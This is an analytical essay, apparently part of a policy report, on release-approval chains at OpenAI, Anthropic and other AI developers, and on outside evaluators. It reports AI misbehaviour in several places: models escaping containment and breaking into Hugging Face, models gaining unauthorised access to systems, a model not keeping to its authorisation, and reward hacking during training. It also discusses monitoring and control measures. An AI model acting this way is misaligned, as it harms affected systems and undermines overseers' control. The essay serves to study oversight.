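The advisory group can't delay a release by withholding its advice. Management may decide without it, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster". If the group finds the safeguards too weak, the framework suggests it recommend stronger ones or different release conditions. It could presumably also recommend against any release, but the framework doesn't list that option. The group commits to keeping its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so it has to consider the promoter's convenience.

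The group does have the final say on approving the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to severe harm, and on doubtful cases about whether the framework covers a model.

Management appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and sets the budget and staffing for safety work. The members report to management, depend on it for their careers, and get most of their information from staff who also report to it. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI publishes its reasons for major releases, but the framework doesn't require it to publish the recommendation, so the public may not learn when management overrules the group.

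The board committee has more independence, but an OpenAI release goes ahead unless the committee or the board intervenes, whereas a South African PPP can't go ahead until the Treasury approves it. The committee therefore has to spot a problem in time, relying largely on what management tells it.

### Who can change the rules

Management also has the final say on changes to the framework, after hearing from the advisory group. In April 2025 it dropped persuasion from the dangers it tracks. OpenAI said that the risks of persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and that other policies would address them. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that one had to wonder whether OpenAI was "simply focused on chasing revenues". South Korea's government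 faced a similar suspicion when it changed the pass mark for its feasibility studies. There was a respectable argument for both changes, but in each case the promoter decided on the change.

The same version lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions limit a race to the bottom, though OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

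### How the chain developed

Before it had a safety framework, OpenAI shared a Deployment Safety Board with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board was supposed to approve both companies' major releases. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without that approval. Microsoft disputed his account, then confirmed that it had used an early version of the model. The approval rule was an arrangement between two companies that both wanted the product released, and Microsoft could launch without the board's approval.

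In December 2023 OpenAI created the Safety Advisory Group to prepare management and the board for safety decisions. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o, released that May, into about a week, and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were over. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. If the account is right, the company set the launch date before it had the evidence, much as the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman planned to attend a reactor's ground-breaking before the commission had voted on its permit.

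OpenAI (2024) announced the board's Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as one of the first four members. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and Altman was helping to oversee his own decisions. That September, OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and Altman was no longer a member. The committee and the full board gained the authority to delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns.

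In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated mission as well as profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, agreed not to oppose the restructuring, on several conditions:

- The Safety and Security Committee had to remain part of the non-profit foundation.
- Its chair could not be a director of the company.
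- The committee could require safeguards, or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own thresholds allowed the release to go ahead.
- On safety questions, the company's directors had to consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

These conditions matter more than the earlier changes because management can't remove them by rewriting the framework. They still left the committee close to the company. Apart from Kolter, the foundation's directors at the time, including Altman, also sat on the company's board.

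OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework. The framework commits OpenAI not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but OpenAI decides what level is acceptable. OpenAI presents material changes to the board committee and publishes its reasons for them within 30 days.

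### Who gains from a release

Neither of OpenAI's frameworks limits the pay or shareholdings of the people who apply them. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he had no shares in OpenAI, and he received none in the 2025 restructuring. This gave the person with the final say less to gain directly from a release than most chief executives have. He is still a promoter, because his standing depends on the company's products.

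OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, and the members of the advisory group, as company leaders, presumably own some. In October 2025, current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion worth. The foundation owned about 26% of the company after the restructuring, so its assets may lose value if the committee halts an important release.

That same month, Altman said a stock-market listing was the company's most likely path, given how much capital it needed. A company preparing to sell shares has an extra reason to keep to its release dates, because investors will judge its growth. There is no public evidence that this changed a particular decision. Unlike the closing fee at Partnerships UK, the value of shares depends on more than one release. A disaster could cost shareholders far more than a delay, so owning shares also gives staff some reason to be careful.

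### The pauses after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped containment during testing, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let them resume one by one under tighter controls. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold while it used smaller-scale training and tests to check the models' behaviour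 and its own safeguards.

The attack was one reason for the pauses, and the other was Astra, a model still in development. On 7 August, after internal tests, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules.

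OpenAI said the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. Its new monitoring uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. The share of OpenAI's total computing must therefore be smaller than "a fifth of the machine", as Constantin (2026) described it in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

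OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The FAA had similarly failed to recognise how dangerous MCAS was.

One new rule lets staff below senior management stop work. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. They are therefore expected to stop work even when they are unsure, whereas a recommendation from the advisory group does not by itself stop a release. But the rule covers only training, testing and internal use, not the decision to release a model.

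A similar alarm came in September, when a model reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until 1 October. It isn't clear who ordered this pause or the shorter ones in the summer, or whether the advisory group or the board committee had any part in them.

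### The release of GPT-6 Astra

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical threshold. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations would get it first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and software developers. OpenAI kept the most advanced cyber features for a small group of trusted testers, and the federal government had reviewed the model beforehand under a voluntary scheme. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.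 A staged release gives an approver an option between approving a full release and refusing one, and if the safeguards turn out to be weak, fewer people can exploit them at first. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might block some of its customers' legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own framework. In April 2025 it promised to halt development of any Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before it had such a model. It released Astra without having published a revised framework. OpenAI could argue that it specified the safeguards in its August and September posts, and that it stopped the Astra work that didn't meet them.

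However, some Astra work continued after 7 August while OpenAI was still defining the new security requirements. In the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. Applying that practice strictly to Astra in August would have meant stopping all development until the new standard existed. In any case, OpenAI wrote the standard, judged that Astra met it and released the model within four weeks of its first warning.

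We don't know what the advisory group recommended, or whether Altman made the decision himself or delegated it. The committee could have halted the release but evidently didn't. It may have reviewed the evidence and agreed, or relied on management's account.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version of its model. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said OpenAI had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment" for models it releases to users. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

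This is the clearest case in OpenAI's record of the company refusing to release a model. It had planned an October release but stopped it because of its own tests, before the model had caused any known harm outside the company. The timing was also awkward, since companies normally want to show new models at their developers' conferences.

But this refusal cost OpenAI less than refusing to release GPT-6 Astra would have. Customers could already use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI had added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said more models would follow soon. It has given no estimate of the lost revenue. The refusal may also be temporary, since in November the company said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time.

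In her statement, Jain explains the standard but not who applied it. Her department may have recommended the refusal to management, or management may have reached the same view first. If the advisers and the chief executive agreed, the episode doesn't show what would happen in a disagreement.

### The people who do the checking

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounted a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July. The team's original job was to evaluate dangerous capabilities and report to the advisory group. OpenAI disputed this account and said the team remained. A company can move such work to other teams without weakening it, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the people now doing it have the same time and access.

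In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Korbak had been the technical contact for outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. In an open letter to the board committee and the advisory group, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three warned that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied being the source of a leak to the press.

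OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. Even if OpenAI had good grounds, the dismissals reminded the remaining testers that management controls their jobs. Boeing's approvers were in the same position, and some feared the consequences if they reported pressure. OpenAI's staff have still spoken up, and 394 of them signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, according to the letter.

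Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board and the board committee in September. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Having said this publicly before his first decision, he is unlikely to approve releases without scrutiny. But he has to persuade his colleagues, and the public may never learn how he votes.

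### Whether OpenAI can now say no

The case that OpenAI has become willing to refuse rests mainly on its decisions to stop training for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the autumn, delay its largest run and shelve a model it had planned to sell. It also took some precautions before the Hugging Face attack. In July 2025 Altman delayed an open-weight model, which anyone could download and run, for extra safety tests, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. OpenAI could not have recalled the model after release, and it launched the model the next month. OpenAI also says it strengthened its safeguards in June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

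Sceptics can point out that OpenAI's most demanding steps all came after July 2026. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI stressed its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack. This is partly convincing, because the Astra test results would have called for stricter security anyway. But OpenAI dates many of the changes from the attack, and it had left the escaped model unmonitored until then. By late September it also faced close scrutiny from researchers and government officials, and Altman had endorsed a rival's call to slow development, so releasing a model with known faults would have been unusually embarrassing.

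The earlier worked example of an approver's pay shows how this could happen without any change in who decides. The approver who earned a closing fee and took the blame for both kinds of mistake accepted deals with up to a 60% chance of going bad. If a public scandal doubles the blame for a bad approval, that limit falls to 33%, but it will rise again if the scandal fades and nothing else has changed.

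On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any advanced training run. By 18 November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. These reviews make it harder for a release to go ahead simply because nobody objected. But OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, which is weaker than a promise that they will be.

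California sued OpenAI in November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that its internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He counted 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, including the Hugging Face attack. No court has yet tested these claims. OpenAI also agreed that month to give four outside organisations access to its models and safeguards.

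On the evidence so far, OpenAI does refuse some releases, but management seems to decide when. The attorneys general gave the board committee the power to overrule management, and there is no public sign that the committee has ever done so. The public record would look the same whether management always stopped dangerous releases first or the committee simply trusted management.

OpenAI could publish the advisory group's recommendation with each major release, with security details removed. Congress required this of the Atomic Energy Commission's safety advisers in 1957, so the commissioners could still overrule them, but not without the public knowing.

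## Release approval at Anthropic and other AI developers

OpenAI leaves release decisions to its chief executive or someone he designates. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the company's safety framework. In one situation, the board and an independent trust must also agree.

### Anthropic's approval chain

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) centres on a risk report, which the company publishes every three to six months. The report covers all its public models, plus any internal model that poses significantly greater risks than those already covered. It goes through four steps:

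1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether plans for development and release can go ahead.
4. They send their decision, the report and the internal comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

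Anthropic doesn't explain what happens if the two approvers disagree. The officer also proposes changes to the policy, checks major contracts against it, oversees the resources for implementing it and decides how to interpret unclear parts. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A co-founder can say no to a chief executive more easily than a mid-level safety manager can, but probably also owns a lot of shares. Anthropic has confidentially filed a draft for a stock-market listing, and a recent funding round valued it at $965 billion.

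Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company, and planned for the trust to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trust receives regular briefings. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. But the trust normally learns about a decision only after the two executives have made it.

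The exception is marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers that other companies' models already pose. If that argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the report. This is the strongest check in the policy, and it applies to the argument that someone promoting a release would find most convenient. Its weakness is that someone must judge whether the argument played a "major role", and questions of interpretation go to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

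Anthropic doesn't write a risk report for every release. If, between reports, it releases a model significantly more capable than earlier ones, it publishes a separate analysis of the risks, but the board and the trust don't have to approve it.

Anthropic's staff have better ways to object than Boeing's approvers had. At least 200 employees see the full risk report. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the officer or to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and a complaint about the officer can go to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect people who complain, but it still decides their pay and promotions.

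### The earlier commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic committed not to train or release models unless it had adequate safeguards in place. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, however, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company could use temporary measures that reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

Version 3.0 replaced this with narrower commitments. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the speed of AI progress. Anthropic will delay such a model in two situations:

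- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then waits until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained that risk. It then waits until its own precautions are as good.

Anthropic doesn't commit to any delay if a careless rival is close behind. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. After readers raised the point, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

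Anthropic (2026) argued in its announcement of the new version that the old approach depended on other developers and governments following its lead, and that governments had moved slowly. It also found its danger thresholds much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. A single company might be unable to build some of the safeguards for later models. Anthropic said it could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

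The policy adds that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace. This argument has some merit. In the earlier worked example, a gain of 10 and a loss of 40 put the limit on the chance of failure at 20%. If a rival's similar model would have caused the same damage anyway half the time, a release that goes badly adds an expected loss of only 20, and the limit rises to 33%.

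But the rival can make the same calculation about Anthropic's model. If each treats the other's release as inevitable, both will take risks that neither would have taken alone. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, had already warned that developers who measure their risk against competitors could collectively weaken standards.

Anthropic's own account of the old policy also counts against the change. The company says the policy led it to develop better filters for dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons, because staff had to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. The new version has a Frontier Safety Roadmap with public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments". The company will grade its progress openly, but missing a goal doesn't by itself delay a model's release.

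The timing also invites suspicion. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would have brought further duties under the old policy, which Anthropic rewrote just before those duties were likely to apply. This doesn't prove a bad motive, since a company that honestly believed its promise was unworkable would also want to drop it before it applied. Management also couldn't make the change alone, because Anthropic's board has to approve changes to the policy after consulting the trust, whereas at OpenAI management has the final say.

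### The 2026 pauses

Anthropic interrupted its work several times in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026):

| When | What Anthropic stopped or undid | Why |
|---|---|---|
| February | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, a new model | The model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks |
| April, for about a month | Changes to the environments (sets of tasks) in which it trains models | Staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them |
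| April to early summer | Development of most new product features | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences |
| August | Cyber tests of unreleased models, by outsiders and briefly by its own staff, and higher-risk training for several weeks | Models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests |

Anthropic's August pause covered only reinforcement learning in its higher-risk environments, but press reports made it sound broader. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) was more accurate. Outside cyber tests resumed after Anthropic had asked the testers to disconnect their systems from the internet, confirm this before each test and monitor the model throughout.

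Anthropic hasn't named who ordered the pauses. It says its security team directed the April effort to strengthen its defences. That effort took priority over research where necessary and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to what it did before. A security team that can take engineers away from products has real power, though it presumably had Amodei's backing.

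The April freeze also showed how checks fail when there is a lot to review. Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems and reinstated them only once they were fixed. But in some cases human reviewers had dismissed automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Boeing's engineers had similarly explained away a colleague's concerns about MCAS. Anthropic is now making it harder for reviewers to dismiss a warning.

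Anthropic took the February and April steps before any of the publicised incidents, so it wasn't acting only under public pressure. But those steps interrupted training, testing and product work, and are only indirect evidence of how the two approvers would treat a finished model that customers were waiting for.

The approvers may not have had the right evidence. In a later analysis of the incidents, Anthropic wrote that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Approvers with no stake in the business would have seen the same audits. Anthropic has since added tests that target the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without going outside the permitted area.

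### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gives much less detail. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a danger threshold can go to the public only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable, but the framework doesn't identify this function. It is probably the laboratory's Launch Review forum, which Google (2026) says approves model releases. A separate council of senior Google managers and board members of its parent company, Alphabet, complements the forum.

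Google DeepMind's framework covers governance in a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter article, called that section thin and complained that the company still relied on its own judgement, with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind can also treat the weak safeguards on other companies' models as a reason to accept a release, and it has no equivalent of Anthropic's rule that the board and trust must approve in such cases.

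It is stricter than Anthropic about models that only its own staff use. Once a model reaches a threshold for speeding up AI research or evading human control, high-risk internal use also needs advance approval. Google DeepMind (2025) had earlier extended its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced research abilities. Anthropic's main duty is to publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, by which time its staff may have been using the model for weeks.

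| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts draft the risk report | Not identified |
| Who has the final say | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | "Appropriate governance function" |
| Who outside management can block | Board committee and board | Board and trust, if marginal risk plays a major role | Nobody identified |
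| Internal use | Safety review before a model moves from research to internal use | Risk analysis, possibly after use begins | Approval in advance for high-risk use, but not for the risk of misuse by staff |

Twelve developers had published frontier AI safety frameworks by late 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. Under Microsoft's 2025 framework, the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates, receive the recommendation on a risky model and decide whether to approve it. This approval chain is short, but the officers are at least responsible for governance rather than sales.

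Meta's 2025 framework left release decisions to a leadership team, after a review by research and product teams and other specialists. Meta has since adopted a new framework, which it describes as significantly more rigorous in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Elon Musk's company xAI planned in its 2025 framework to appoint a "risk owner" for each major danger, such as cyberattacks. A risk owner who can't stop a release is only an adviser.

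### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, mostly at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta rewrote their frameworks in 2026, after this scoring.

The median score for governance was 20%. A company that adopted the best practice among its competitors on each governance criterion would have scored 75%, and this gap was the widest of the four areas studied. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that governance can borrow from other industries, while analyzing AI risks needs methods that researchers are still developing. If so, developers could improve their approval arrangements fairly quickly, since deciding who can veto a release doesn't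 require new methods.

The criteria most relevant to approval include a management committee for risk, defined rules for go or no-go decisions, an executive risk officer, internal audit and board oversight. Anthropic scored 75% on the risk officer criterion, G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each, and the other eight developers scored 0%. Seven of the 12 scored 0% on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and Stelling and colleagues often couldn't tell who made the final decision or had a veto.

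They acknowledge that they scored written commitments, not behaviour, and that scoring involves judgement. The difference between commitments and behaviour matters a lot for approval, because Boeing's approval unit would probably have scored well on its written commitments.

Companies also have a legal reason to keep their commitments vague. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, and a promise to "consider" something is hard to breach. The fine is small for these companies, but a finding that one of them had broken its safety rules could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. The law is meant to hold developers to their commitments, but it may also discourage them from making precise ones.

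### Approving internal use

Many of the incidents in 2026 involved models that the public couldn't use, so a rule that applies only at release comes too late to prevent them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that develops it. They expect developers to keep more of their best models to themselves, because a model that automates AI research helps its developer get further ahead. They worry most about a model that secretly pursues its own goals while helping to build its successors.

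A report by Stix and colleagues for the testing organisation Apollo Research recommends that each company create two bodies, an Internal Deployment Team and an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board. These would supervise decisions about internal use and enforce rules on which staff can use a model and for what, through technical monitoring and human review. Stix and colleagues found precedents in the rules on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, which already restrict who can handle these materials inside the organisations that work with them.

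A separate approval body makes particular sense for internal releases, because the developer's own researchers will use the model. With a public release, the people who check the model are at least not the people it is meant for. Inside the company, the researchers who know the model well enough to judge it may also want it for their own work, which slows down with every week of delay. That gives them a reason to push for release even if they receive no bonus for it.

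A board that met monthly to approve every version of a model would halt research while competitors carried on, because a developer may produce several versions in a week. Anthropic's vetting of training environments fell behind even without a board involved. A board could instead approve the permissions that a class of models gets, such as access to the internet or to the company's own code, and meet again only when someone wanted to widen them. Monitoring staff could stop anything that went outside those permissions, much as OpenAI's teams are now expected to.

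Urgent warnings can also travel quickly through a channel designed for them, although deciding how to respond takes longer than delivering the warning. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites an American system for critical intelligence that, in its first year, cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour.

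A harder objection is that the people who best understand a new model are usually the ones who built it, so a board of outsiders would depend on them for information, as the FAA depended on Boeing. Hastings-Woodhouse, discussing an AI project run by the American government, recommends a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject key decisions. A separate team would estimate the risks so that the board didn't have to rely on the people managing those risks. Few people know enough about frontier models to do either job, and many of them own shares in a developer or may want to work for one. A company could pay board members a flat fee and bar them from holding its shares, but it would be harder to keep the prospect of a future job from influencing their decisions.

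## Outside auditors and government testers of AI models

AI developers also face outside checks from researchers they invite in, auditors a law will soon require them to hire, and governments. Almost none of these outsiders can stop a release. The main exception is the European Commission, the European Union's executive, which has had the power to order a model off the European market since August 2026.

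| Check | Who appoints the checker | Who pays | Access | Can it block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research | Developer | METR relies on donors; others vary | Whatever the developer agrees to | No |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Developer | Anthropic pays Accenture; METR takes no payment | Up to roughly that of the developer's own risk staff | No |
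| External auditor under the White House accord | Developer | Left open | Left open | No |
| Annual audit in Illinois, from 2028 | Developer | Developer, but not by result | All materials reasonably necessary | No |
| Voluntary verification in California, from 2028 | Developer, from organisations the state has designated | Developer, but not by result | Left to the parties | No |
| Outside evaluators under the EU code of practice | Developer | Left to the parties | Enough to test the model | No |
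| European Commission | Commission | Commission | Can demand access, including to source code | Yes, it can restrict or withdraw a model |
| UK AI Security Institute | British government | Taxpayers | By voluntary agreement | No |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Taxpayers | By voluntary agreement | No |

### Evaluators who work by invitation

METR, the non-profit that compared the developers' safety frameworks, also tests their models and reviews their risk assessments. It had very little power in its early work. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it asked people not to think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had signed confidentiality agreements, so it had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody had formally agreed that its results would inform the release.

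METR has since tried to keep its income separate from its verdicts. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no compensation for assessing risks, and it reports that it relies on donations. In *Why donate?*, METR says independent funding helps keep its research accurate. But developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they sell use of a model. METR needs both to do its work, so a developer that disliked a report could hurt METR by withdrawing them, even without paying it a fee.

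Hiring also ties auditors to developers. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explained in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at the leading developers, and to compete with those developers on pay. Its staff therefore know the subject well, but their most likely next employers are the companies they assess.

### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

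The first evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture's fee for the evaluation may be small compared with what it could lose if the wider partnership went badly.

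Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's criteria require evaluators to be independent of the developer, for example by holding no shares in it and receiving no funding from it. Accenture would fail the funding requirement, unless Anthropic means to apply the independence criteria only to evaluators with the fullest access.

According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal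 the redacted information.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started here, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.
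- METR, in the top tier, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

The lowest tier offers the public little protection, because Anthropic decides whether anyone reads the findings. It may still help Anthropic find flaws that its own staff missed.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will put a team of six inside the company for four months to examine four claims: that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers, that tough tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information but can't do so merely because a finding is unfavourable.

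The terms are stricter for what employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. A published refusal would embarrass OpenAI, but the company would still have kept the information private.

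Some employees may not talk to outside evaluators at all. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed his account. Whether or not he is right, employees who believe him will be careful about what they tell Apollo's team.

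The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, praises OpenAI's choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because evaluators don't get the same access as employees. They get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers have, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI can reasonably reply that Apollo needs less for its four questions than METR does for a general review of risk. But an evaluator who sees only the material for an agreed question is unlikely to find problems that nobody thought to ask about.

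Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking, where regulators place permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. He said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process, whereas six people will spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Another difference is that bank inspectors work for an agency that can give the bank orders, and the bank can't choose them.

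### The White House accord

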